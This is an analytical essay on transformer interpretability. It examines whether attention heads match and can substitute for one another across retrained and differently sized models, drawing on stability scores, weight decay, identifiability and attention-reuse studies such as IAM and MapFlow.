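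When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer of the other copy. In the middle layers, more of the matches came from neighbouring layers. Some jobs may be done one layer earlier or later in another copy. In the smallest Pythia model, for example, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token tended to form in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. A same-layer search would miss such a counterpart and give the head a low stability score. But the dip in stability also appears when all layers are searched, so these shifts explain only part of it.

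A head's best match may be in the same layer without being its true counterpart. If heads at one depth tend to be diffuse and heads at another sharp, even a head with no true counterpart will usually be most similar to one at its own depth. Repeating the all-layer search with shuffled rows would show how many same-layer matches arise this way.

Bali and colleagues also compared heads by their outputs instead of their attention matrices. For each head they computed the distances between its outputs on different prompts, then used a method called meta-SNE to draw a map on which heads with similar sets of distances lie close together. Heads from models of different sizes grouped by relative depth, so heads halfway through an 8-layer model lay near heads halfway through a 12-layer one. Bali and colleagues infer that relative depth determines a head's function more than the number of layers does.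 The map doesn't establish this, because heads in one layer all read the same residual stream and may separate the same prompts even if they do different jobs. It does support the narrower claim that depths correspond across models.

### Query weights and sharp attention

Bali and colleagues looked for properties that go with low stability among each layer's query, key, value and output weights and in the normalisation step before attention. Besides prompt length, the property that stood out was the size of the query weights. Layers with a larger average norm of the query weights tended to be less stable:

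| Layers in the model | Configurations | Negative correlations | Median | Weakest and strongest | Needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | −1 | all exactly −1 or +1 | not possible |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | −0.87 | −0.22, −0.96 | ±0.95 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.68 | −0.03, −0.84 | ±0.71 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.51, −0.82 | ±0.58 |

Each correlation has only as many data points as the model has layers. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the perfect correlations in the 2-layer models reflect only which layer had the larger weights. Of the other 18 correlations, four are individually significant. All 18 are negative, which is hard to explain by chance. But both quantities may change gradually with depth, and any property that peaks in the middle of the network would correlate with the dip.

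There is a simple way in which larger query weights could lower the score without making the copies less alike. As *QUEST* (2026) explains, the size of a token's query scales all of its scores before the softmax, so a larger query makes the attention sharper. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves how wide a range of scores sharp attention needs. To give one of $N$ tokens a share of at least $1-\epsilon$, the highest score must exceed the lowest by at least

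$$\ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

With 50 visible tokens, if the other 49 have equal attention scores before the softmax, a token's score must exceed theirs by 3.9 to receive half the attention and by 6.1 to receive 90%. Normalisation largely fixes the size of a head's input, so gaps this large usually require large query or key weights.

Sharper attention then lowers the cosine of imperfect matches. Suppose the scores in a long row follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both heads, and that the two heads' scores have a correlation of $\rho$. The calculation used earlier for unrelated heads now gives

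$$\cos \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\,e^{s+t}}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{2s}} = \frac{e^{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}}{e^{2\sigma^2}} = e^{-\sigma^2(1-\rho)}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the two heads' scores for the same token.

| Spread of scores $\sigma$ | Unrelated heads ($\rho=0$) | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

In the last column, the two heads match equally well in which tokens they attend to in all three rows, but their cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.64. Only a perfect match ($\rho=1$) is unaffected. Sharper attention in the middle layers could by itself make those layers both less stable and more distinctive, and it would be consistent with their larger query weights. This is an inference from the formula, since Bali and colleagues do not report how sharp the attention is in each layer.

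The norm of the query weights is also an imperfect guide to sharpness, because smaller key weights can cancel the effect of larger query weights. The standard deviation of the scores before the softmax would be a better measure.

### Adam and AdamW

Because large weights were associated with low stability, Bali and colleagues tested whether weight decay would make heads more stable. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay, clearly raised stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, was nearly the same with AdamW as without it.

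At each training step, after the usual update, AdamW subtracts $\gamma\lambda\theta$ from each weight $\theta$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*). For their small models, Bali and colleagues used $\gamma=0.0001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so each step removes one part in 100,000. They trained on five texts at a time. If each text filled the model's window of 1,024 tokens, training on 2 billion tokens took about 390,000 steps. Over that many steps, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to 2% of its original size, so weights stay large only if the other updates keep increasing their size.

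The small models had the same learning rate with Adam and AdamW, so learning rate does not confound that comparison. For the GPT-2 copies, Bali and colleagues also doubled the learning rate, from 0.00005 with Adam to 0.0001 with AdamW. The higher stability of the AdamW copies could therefore come from the learning rate, the weight decay or both. That result is also based on only four comparison models for each optimizer.

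Weight decay may have changed the models in other ways even though their perplexity was similar. Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay and found that those with more decay often learned new tasks better afterwards, sometimes even when they had predicted text slightly worse before the extra training. They also report that weight decay regularises the attention matrices, and cite earlier work in which it reduced the rank of attention layers. If a head has fewer independent directions to use, separate training runs may have fewer ways to differ, in which case the higher stability would be real.

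AdamW could also raise the matching scores by making attention less sharp. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) found that a weight decay of 0.8 shrank the query and key weights in both layers of a small transformer. Smaller query and key weights reduce the spread of attention scores, which raises the cosine of every imperfect match. By the formula above, a 21% smaller spread would raise a cosine of 0.70 to 0.80, even if the copies agreed no better than before. That this happened in the models of Bali and colleagues is only an inference. They checked that AdamW reduced the size of the head outputs, but those also depend on the value and output weights, so the check does not show whether attention became less sharp.

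The control compares attention scores before the softmax. For each pair of heads, it computes the correlation $\rho$ between their scores for the visible tokens in each row, then averages over rows and prompts. Multiplying a head's query weights by a positive constant doesn't change $\rho$. If AdamW copies have a higher $\rho$ than Adam copies, they really agree more. If only the cosine is higher, the improvement comes from flatter attention.

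This correlation counts tokens that receive almost no attention as much as the others, so a second control is useful. One can rescale the scores of all heads to the same spread, apply the softmax again and repeat the matching. The row-shuffling baseline would not be enough, because with $\rho=0.8$ the corrected score still falls from 0.78 to 0.60 as the spread rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

### The residual stream

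Bali and colleagues also compared the copies' residual streams at each layer, just after the heads had added their outputs. The similarity of the residual streams was higher than the stability of the heads in every configuration, and the choice of Adam or AdamW made little difference. They suggest that the shared residual stream may explain why copies with different attention patterns give similar answers.

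The two numbers are not on a common scale, however. Bali and colleagues compared attention heads by the cosine similarity of their attention matrices, and the residual stream by CKA with an RBF kernel. The RBF kernel replaces the dot product of two vectors with $e^{-d^2/2w^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $w$ is a chosen width. In the code that Kornblith and colleagues published, the setting that Bali and colleagues report sets $w$ to the median distance. Each vector then has a similarity of 1 to itself and about 0.61 to a vector at the median distance.

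This can make unrelated activations look very similar. Random vectors with many entries are all about equally far apart, so both models' tables have 1 on the diagonal and roughly 0.61 everywhere else, even though the vectors have nothing in common. For 100 random vectors with 512 entries each, the expected CKA is about 0.9. It falls to about 0.5 if the activations vary in only 64 directions, and to 0.16 with 4,500 vectors instead of 100. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and Bali and colleagues don't specify whether they used one vector per prompt or one per token, so the chance level for their result is unknown.

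McCann provides better evidence that residual streams are similar across seeds. After the single rotation described earlier, an autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70M copy explained 85 to 99% of the variation in another copy's residual stream. The autoencoder's individual features matched less well. McCann compared how strongly each feature responded to the same tokens in the two copies, and even after the rotation, the average correlation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

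A fair test of whether heads vary more than the residual stream would apply the same measure to both, such as debiased CKA on the outputs of matched heads and on the residual stream at the same tokens. The comparison would still favor finding the residual stream more similar across copies, because the stream carries each token's embedding and every copy reads the same tokens.

AdamW raised the stability of heads but not of the residual stream. This would be expected if AdamW mostly made attention flatter, but CKA may have been too high in both cases to reveal a real improvement.

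### Stability and the damage from removing a head

Bali and colleagues also tested whether the unstable heads are unimportant. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. For each layer, they correlated this rise with the stability of the heads. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers. Bali and colleagues conclude that unstable heads matter more for the model's performance in later layers than in earlier ones.

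The evidence for this is thin. Each correlation covers only the heads of one layer in one anchor model. If there were no real relationship, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.38 with 8 heads and 0.26 with 16. A single head that causes a very large rise in perplexity can also determine the correlation, so a rank correlation would be safer. Repeating the experiment with each of the 50 copies as the anchor model would show whether the trend is consistent.

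If the trend is real, inactive heads may explain much of it. Heads that attend mostly to an attention sink match easily across copies, and zeroing them does little damage if their output is close to zero. A later layer with several such heads and a few active ones would have a negative correlation even if its active heads were as reproducible as those in other layers. But unused heads are not always stable. In a small model that McCann trained to track brackets, two of the eight heads had almost no effect on the loss, and their weights differed widely between seeds. Repeating the analysis without the sink heads would show how much of the trend they cause.

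The choice of ablation also affects the result. Zero ablation removes a head's average output, which later layers may rely on, along with everything that varies with the text. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, so it removes only the variation. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a blog post, describes a head in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to drive a feature for repeated text. Zeroing the head cut the feature by 57%, but mean ablation raised it by 7%. That is one head in one model, but *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found the same sensitivity to experimental details in three well-known circuits.

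Zero ablation could inflate the correlation in the stability result. A diffuse head that writes nearly the same vector at every token will have a high stability score, and zeroing it may do considerable damage. If most diffuse heads are in early layers, the inflation would occur mainly there and could explain part of the apparent trend with depth. Mean ablation would test this with little extra work.

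Another reason for caution is that a head's importance may vary from copy to copy. McCann used the effects of removing ten components of the bracket model (its eight heads and two MLP layers) to predict the effects of removing the corresponding components in four retrained copies. The correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, although the copies gave almost the same answers as the original.

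### Scope and later evidence

The largest models in the study have 124 million parameters. In larger models, stronger attention sinks could raise stability scores and greater depth could lower them, so the results do not reliably predict what the method would find in a model with billions of parameters. Bali and colleagues kept most training settings fixed and left a wider search to future work. They say they chose these models partly because they had limited computing resources.

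Each of their plots also uses a single anchor model. Averaging over the 49 comparison models evens out the differences between them, but not the peculiarities of the anchor. With the published weights, one could use every copy as the anchor in turn and measure how much each layer's stability varies. These 50 results would not be fully independent, since each pair of copies contributes to two of them, but they would show whether the dip at layer 5 is typical.

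As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the study or a rebuttal. The closest later work uses other measures. McCann's results concern the residual stream and whole components. Maiorca and colleagues compared how attention is distributed over depth in models from different developers, but did not match individual heads. Agreement was closest between a model and a further-trained version of it, and weakest between unrelated models.

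A replication could use the nine public seeds of Pythia that Trott used, without training new models. These seeds come in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, so the largest are more than three times the size of GPT-2 small. They also include checkpoints from throughout training, which could show whether the middle layers are unstable from the start or diverge later.

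## Whether matched heads can stand in for one another

Bali and colleagues measure whether two heads attend alike, but carrying a circuit over from one model to another requires heads that do the same job. The most direct test is to substitute one head for the other and measure how much worse the model predicts text. We can replace only a head's attention matrix with its match's, keeping the head's own value and output weights, or replace everything the head writes. Researchers have tried swapping attention matrices on a large scale. This works better than one might expect, but it can't show whether the two heads pass on the same information.

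### The same attention with different effects

A head's output is $A\,X\,W_V W_O$. If we reverse the sign of $W_O$, the attention matrix $A$ stays the same but every vector the head writes points the other way. The name movers in GPT-2 small and the heads that make the same names less likely are nearly such a pair.

To see what a swap would do to the model's predictions, multiply the head's output by $W_U$, the last weight matrix of the model, which turns a vector into a score for every possible next token:

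$$\Delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\;x_j\,W_VW_OW_U$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$. The sum is the head's direct effect on the scores at token $i$, leaving aside the later layers and the final normalisation. Suppose two heads have identical attention matrices, so their cosine similarity is 1, and both give 0.8 of their attention to "Anna". If they gave it all their attention, one would raise the score of "Anna" by 2 and the other would lower it by 2. At 0.8, the effects are +1.6 and −1.6. Replacing one head with the other therefore changes the odds of "Anna" against any unaffected word by a factor of $e^{3.2}$, or about 25.

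The vectors $x_j$ can also differ between models. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues found that BERT's vectors contain more information from the surrounding text in deeper layers, although the original token usually remains the largest single contributor. Two layer 8 heads in different models may therefore both attend to the position of "Anna" but pick up different information, because the models' earlier layers have stored different information there.

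Two retrained copies of a model learn from the same data with the same training objective, so heads with similar attention patterns probably produce similar outputs more often than random pairs do. How much more often is unknown, and the stability score provides no evidence about it.

### Different attention with the same output

The converse is also possible: two different attention matrices can give the same output. Take row $i$ of a head's attention matrix, with weights $a$ over the $i$ visible tokens, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $x_jW_VW_O$ of those tokens. The head writes $aT$. If we change the weights from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the output stays the same and the row still sums to 1 when

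$$\delta\,T=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\delta_j=0$$

These are linear equations in $i$ unknowns. $T$ is computed from value vectors with $d$ entries, so it has at most $d$ independent columns, and $\delta T=0$ gives at most $d$ independent equations. The condition on the sum adds one more. If $i$ is greater than $d+1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution exists. The softmax makes every weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of $\delta$ keeps them all positive. Brunner and colleagues proved this and describe such attention weights as not identifiable, because they can't be determined from the head's output.

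GPT-2 small has 64-dimensional heads, so the guarantee starts at the 66th token. On shorter rows, the same thing happens only if the vectors in $T$ are related, for instance because two tokens have the same vector and attention can move freely between them.

Two attention rows can have low cosine similarity and still produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, the rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1, although their cosine similarity is only 0.49.

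Sharp attention rows can change in fewer ways without changing the head's output. If a row puts all its attention on one token, any change has to take weight from that token, and the output can stay the same only if that token's vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. This is impossible if, for example, that token's vector is the longest in the text.

Exact non-identifiability hardly matters for the stability scores. The main prompts have 15 to 80 tokens, so in GPT-2 small it is guaranteed for at most the last 15 rows of the longest prompts. Approximate non-identifiability could matter more. If nearly all the variation in a head's values lies along 10 directions, then from the 12th token onwards some changes in attention make almost no difference to the output. A low attention similarity is therefore weak evidence that two diffuse heads do different things.

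Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention that has no effect. They split each row into a component that $T$ maps to zero and a perpendicular component, which they call effective attention. In BERT, which also has 64-dimensional heads, effective and raw attention were identical on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts grew towards 128 tokens. Raw attention to the separator token peaked in the middle layers, but this peak was absent from effective attention, which fits the idea that the token serves as an attention sink.

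Effective attention can contain negative weights, and its rows need not sum to 1. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) therefore add the condition that each row sums to 1 before they project, and call the result efficient attention. Replacing one efficient attention matrix with another changed the model's predictions, which they take as evidence against the view that attention weights explain nothing. Efficient attention can still contain negative weights, although they argue that it can't. With the values 0, 1 and 2 from above, the row (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which sums to 1 and gives the same output.

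One could compute the matching score from effective attention. The score would then depend slightly on what the head passes on, because $T$ depends on the values, but two heads with opposite output weights would still score 1.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors also matters. A head can use an alternative attention row only if some query can produce it. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers has to satisfy 64 equations to keep the output the same, so usually no other query works. Retrained copies have different keys, however, so two copies could still produce the same output from different attention rows.

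### Lending a small model's attention to a large one

The most direct test of matched attention comes from work on making large models cheaper to run. In *IAM* (July 2025), Zhao and colleagues ran a small and a large model on the same text, found the small model's most similar head for each head of the large one by cosine, and replaced the large model's attention matrices with the matches:

$$A_i\;\leftarrow\;A'_{f(i)},\qquad f(i)=\arg\max_j\,\cos(A_i,A'_j)$$

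The large model kept its own values and output weights. It saved computation by not computing queries and keys in the layers with borrowed attention.

This procedure chooses the match anew for each text instead of averaging over a prompt set, as the procedure for retrained copies does. The limits of 20 and 100 tokens mentioned earlier apply to this choice. If a prompt has fewer than 20 tokens, the large model first generates text on its own until there are 20. The match then stays fixed for the rest of the text, even when the prompt has 8,192 tokens.

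Zhao and colleagues replaced the attention in the second half of Qwen2-72B, a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, and measured its log perplexity on WikiText-2. They tested five ways of choosing the match. Without any replacement, the log perplexity was 2.136.

| How they chose the match | Attention from Qwen2-0.5B | Attention from Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 2.577 | 2.414 |
| Cosine, with the borrowed matrix rescaled to the original norm | 2.562 | 2.421 |
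| Sum of absolute differences | 2.589 | 2.427 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.878 | 2.514 |
| Pearson correlation | 4.976 | 5.376 |

Cosine matching with Qwen2-7B raised ordinary perplexity from 8.5 to 11.2, which means the average probability of the correct next token (a geometric mean) fell by about a quarter. The loss is noticeable but small for a model with 2,560 attention matrices replaced at once. Matching by the sum of absolute differences worked almost as well. That sum is twice the total variation distance added up over the rows, so cosine similarity and total variation distance, the two leading measures for comparing attention, both seem usable here.

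The result for Pearson correlation is strange. A log perplexity of 5.376 is a perplexity of 216, so the model had almost stopped working. Yet Pearson correlation is just cosine similarity after subtracting each matrix's average entry, which on 100 tokens lowers the inner product and both squared norms by 1.98. A sharp head has a squared norm of 100, so the subtraction barely affects it. Even a completely even head, with a squared norm of 5.2, keeps more than half of it. The two measures should therefore give the same match for most heads. Pearson correlation was also the only measure that did worse with the larger of the two small models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable but don't explain the size of the gap. An error in their code could be responsible. The code is public, so someone could check, but until then the result is a poor reason to avoid Pearson correlation.

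A comparison with randomly matched heads would have been useful. If random heads from the small model also gave a log perplexity of around 5, matching by cosine similarity would be the main reason for the 2.414 result. If they gave 2.6, these layers would work nearly as well with almost any attention. A fixed pattern, with most of the attention on the first token and the rest spread over recent ones, would be a stronger baseline.

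The benchmark results are less informative about matching, because Zhao and colleagues had first fine-tuned the small model so that its attention would suit the large one. With 30% of the layers replaced, the large model then did almost as well as the original on four kinds of task. They write that the tuning lowered perplexity. The labels in their table indicate the opposite, but if the labels were swapped by mistake, perplexity with half the layers replaced fell from 11.99 to 10.32.

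#### Similar layers are not the safest to replace

Attention similarity was not a good guide to whether heads could stand in for one another. Excluding the first two layers, heads in the first half of Qwen2-72B had closer matches in Qwen2-7B than heads in the second half. But replacing the layers with the highest average similarity harmed the model more than replacing the same number of layers at the end.

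Zhao and colleagues suspect that errors from early layers build up through later ones. In another experiment, which supports this, they replaced eight layers at a time. Log perplexity fell steadily as the replaced block moved later in the model, from 4.6 for the first eight layers to 2.5 for the last eight. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were less regular. The score was lowest, at 0.544, when they replaced the second block, which lies in the part of the model with close matches. It was above 0.8 for the next three blocks, dropped to 0.678 for the seventh and recovered to 0.83 for the ninth. In Llama 3.1-70B, with attention from Llama 3.2-1B, only the end of the model was safe to replace.

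Replacing a head with one that matches it at a cosine of 0.95 therefore doesn't always harm the model by the same amount. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on what the head does with it and on how many layers follow. Testing whether better matches are better substitutes would require replacing heads one at a time and comparing those within the same layer.

#### One small head for 1,200 large ones

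One head of Qwen2-0.5B was the usual match for over 1,200 of the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B. If matches were spread evenly, each head in the smaller model would match about 14 in the larger one. The smaller model's first forty heads were hardly ever chosen.

Those 1,200 heads may share an attention pattern, but each has its own value and output weights. *IAM* leaves these weights in place, so the experiment would succeed even if no two of the heads had similar outputs. A name mover and a head that makes names less likely could also swap attention matrices without loss. Good results in this test therefore don't refute the objection about values.

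The test also shows little about which part of a row has to be accurate. A follow-up, *SmallKV* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used the small model's attention only for tokens of middling importance. It kept the large model's own weights for the tokens with the most attention and dropped the least important tokens. Middling tokens were approximated because they tolerate it better, but they could not be left out altogether. In one test with Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 0.482 to 0.148 when the tokens ranked between the top 5% and the top 15% were lost. If the heaviest weights must be exact, a small error on a sharp row could do more harm than a large one on a diffuse row. The cosine partly accounts for this by giving sharp rows more weight.

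### A mixture of heads instead of one match

A head in one model may have no single counterpart in another because several heads share its job. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, allow for this. Their system, MapFlow, lets one model run on another's attention, but it rebuilds each head as a weighted mixture of all the heads in one layer of the other model:

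$$\hat A_i=\sum_k w_{ik}A'_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge0,\quad\sum_k w_{ik}=1$$

The conditions on the weights ensure that every row of the mixture still sums to 1. Matching a single head is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the best mixture always fits at least as well as the best single head from the same layer.

MapFlow pairs layers by counting back from the last layer of each model. When Jin and colleagues rebuilt the attention of Qwen3-1.7B from that of Qwen3-8B, the middle and later layers fitted well. No layer of the larger model fitted the earliest layers well, so the smaller model computes its first few layers itself, usually one to three. Computing 15 layers instead of 3 did not improve results on a set of conversations.

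The poor fit of the earliest layers is surprising because layer 1 had a stability of 1.0 across retrained copies. The first two layers of Qwen2-72B also lacked the high similarity found in the rest of its first half. Early heads may come out the same when models differ only in seed, but not when they differ in size. If so, the high stability of early layers is weaker evidence of universality than it seems.

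In MapFlow, Jin and colleagues use attention similarity to decide which layers can borrow, then train the final weights on how well the model answers. This is sensible for a working system, but it makes the result weaker evidence that similar heads are interchangeable, because training can find any mixture that happens to work. They also report that whether attention transfers depends on the pair of models and has to be tested each time.

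### Models that split text differently

Both systems need two models that use the same tokens. Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B split text differently, so Zhao and colleagues could only measure similarity between their heads. They first aligned the tokens by longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order. Tokens outside that list have no partner. This alignment produced the average best-match cosine of 0.568 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B.

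Wu and colleagues convert tokens to whole words instead, adding up the attention to a word's parts and averaging the attention from them. Both approaches can distort the score. Take the words "on Wednesday night", which Llama-2-7B splits into "on", "Wed", "nes", "day" and "night", while Mistral-7B keeps "Wednesday" whole. Suppose each model has a head that always attends to the previous token, so that the two heads do exactly the same job. If we keep only the rows and columns of shared tokens, we get the following:

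| | Llama head | Mistral head | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens ("on", "night") | [1, 0], [0, 0] | [1, 0], [0, 0] | 1.00 |
| Whole words | [1, 0, 0], [0.33, 0.67, 0], [0, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] | 0.84 |

Using shared tokens gives a perfect score, but all of it comes from the first row, which is the same in every head. It also omits the attention from "night" to the end of "Wednesday". Using whole words keeps that attention, but "nes" and "day" attend to earlier parts of their own word, which looks like attention to the current word. A Mistral head that attends only to the current token would score 0.71 with shared tokens and 0.60 with whole words.

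The alignment could thus explain some of the gap between 0.954 and 0.568, though the direction of its effect is hard to predict. The small size of Llama 3.2-1B is a less likely cause. *SmallKV* reports an average best-match cosine of 0.947 between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B, although it is unclear from the paper whether this compares whole matrices or only the total attention each token receives. *IAM* also worked well with Llama 3.2-1B and a larger Llama model.

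Zhao and colleagues mention that models from one series share an architecture and training data as well as a tokeniser, and that developers sometimes train the small model to imitate the large one. In that case, similar attention would result from the imitation and would not show that separate training runs arrive at the same heads. The high similarity within Qwen2 is therefore not good evidence for the universality hypothesis.

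### When a detector doesn't need matches

Bar-Shalom and colleagues matched heads across model families so that their hallucination detector could work on other models without new labelled data. They pair layers at the same relative depth, then use the Hungarian algorithm within each pair to find the assignment of heads with the smallest total difference between average lookback ratios (how much a head attends to the prompt rather than to the answer so far).

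They compared this with LEMON, a network designed so that its predictions do not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. The more successful of its two versions applies the same calculation to every head separately and averages the results. The scores are averages over six test models, and 50 is chance:

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, heads in their original order | 51.5 |
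| Lookback ratios, heads aligned | 57.1 |
| Probability of each token, no attention | 59.8 |
| LEMON, combining heads and layers | 67.8 |
| LEMON, each head separately | 69.4 |
| LEMON, each head separately, without token probabilities | 65.6 |
| Network like LEMON that depends on the order of heads | 58.7 |

Aligning the heads helped, but the aligned detector still scored lower than one that ignores attention. Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough. This seems right for their purpose, since LEMON does better without matching heads. But it goes too far as a judgment of head matching in general, because the aligned detector is a logistic regression on one number per head, whereas LEMON is a larger network that also receives the attention between eight-token stretches of the answer. Comparing LEMON with the similar network that depends on head order is fairer, but nobody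 aligned the heads for that network.

The alignment is also crude. It treats two heads with an average ratio of 0.6 as identical, whatever they attend to, and on the test model it computes the averages from a single answer. A stronger test would convert the attention matrices to word level, match the heads by cosine similarity and feed the aligned result to the order-dependent network. If that network then came close to LEMON, the matches would have captured most of what the detector needs.

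### What a head's measurements fail to predict

If researchers have already described what the anchor head does, they might apply the same description to a correctly matched head. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this is risky even within a single model.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks with numbers, dates and clock times. Researchers often conclude that a head performs a task if removing the head harms performance, a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output, and restoring that output repairs the harm. Quirke added a harder test, which inserts the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another and checks whether the model switches operations.

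Restoring the output of head 0.0 in Qwen2.5-7B on the prompt, for example, repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. When Quirke moved the head's output from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. But it rose by 1.34 in a control that moved the output between prompts with the same operation. The head evidently carried something about the prompt in general rather than an instruction to add. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored, and none transferred an operation cleanly.

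Some heads may still carry an operation despite these failures, since Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method could insert a known task into a prompt that left the task open, raising the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same insertion could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. Matched heads may also be able to replace one another, because a swap between two models on the same prompt is closer to the repair test, which these heads passed. But if "the head that selects addition" is a doubtful description of a head in the first model, high attention similarity does not make it a better description of the matched head in the second.

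Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested whether measurements of a single head can predict how much removing it harms the model. The measurements included the entropy of the head's attention, its attention to the first and current tokens, and several linear-algebra properties of its attention matrix and weights. A regression fitted to some heads and tested on others explained almost none of the variation in this harm in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m or Llama-3-8B. The same kinds of measurement were much better at identifying a head's type. For induction heads, simple properties of the attention explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly a head showed the induction behaviour.

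Two heads with identical attention matrices get the same value on every measurement Li took from those matrices. If those measurements don't predict importance, a close match in attention probably doesn't guarantee equal importance either. This is not a proof, because the full matrix contains more information than a few summary measurements. But Li suggests that importance depends on how a head is connected to the rest of the model, and an attention matrix does not contain those connections. This would also help explain why the correlations between stability and ablation damage in the retrained copies were so small and noisy.

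### Swapping whole heads

None of these studies replaces a head with everything its match does. For retrained copies, the experiment looks feasible. One first finds the rotation $G$ that turns the comparison model's residual stream into the anchor model's coordinates. With $A$ and $V = XW_VW_O$ for the anchor head and $A'$ and $V'$ for its match, there are then four possible outputs:

| | Anchor head's vectors | Match's vectors, rotated |
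|---|---|---|
| Anchor head's attention | $AV$ (the original) | $AV'G$ |
| Match's attention | $A'V$ (the *IAM* test) | $A'V'G$ (the whole head) |

If $A'V$ works and $AV'G$ doesn't, the heads attend to the same positions but pass on different information. If $A'V'G$ works but both mixed versions fail, the heads produce the same output with different attention patterns.

The loss after each swap needs a scale. Let $L$ be the anchor model's original loss, $L_{\text{mean}}$ its loss when the head always writes its average output, and $L_{\text{swap}}$ its loss after the swap. The share of the head's contribution that the match restores is

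$$R=\frac{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{swap}}}{L_{\text{mean}}-L}$$

A perfect substitute has $R=1$, and a head no better than a constant has $R=0$. Replacing a name mover with a head that makes names less likely would give a negative $R$ on sentences with names. For heads that hardly affect the loss, the denominator is close to zero, so it is better to report the losses themselves.

A poor result could also come from the rotation $G$. To check, one can pass the comparison model's entire residual stream through $G$ at the same layer and run the rest of the anchor model on the result. If the loss stays close to the original, the rotation is good enough, and a head that still fails is a false match. Repeating the swap with the second-best candidate and with a random head from the same layer would show whether a higher attention cosine predicts a better substitute.
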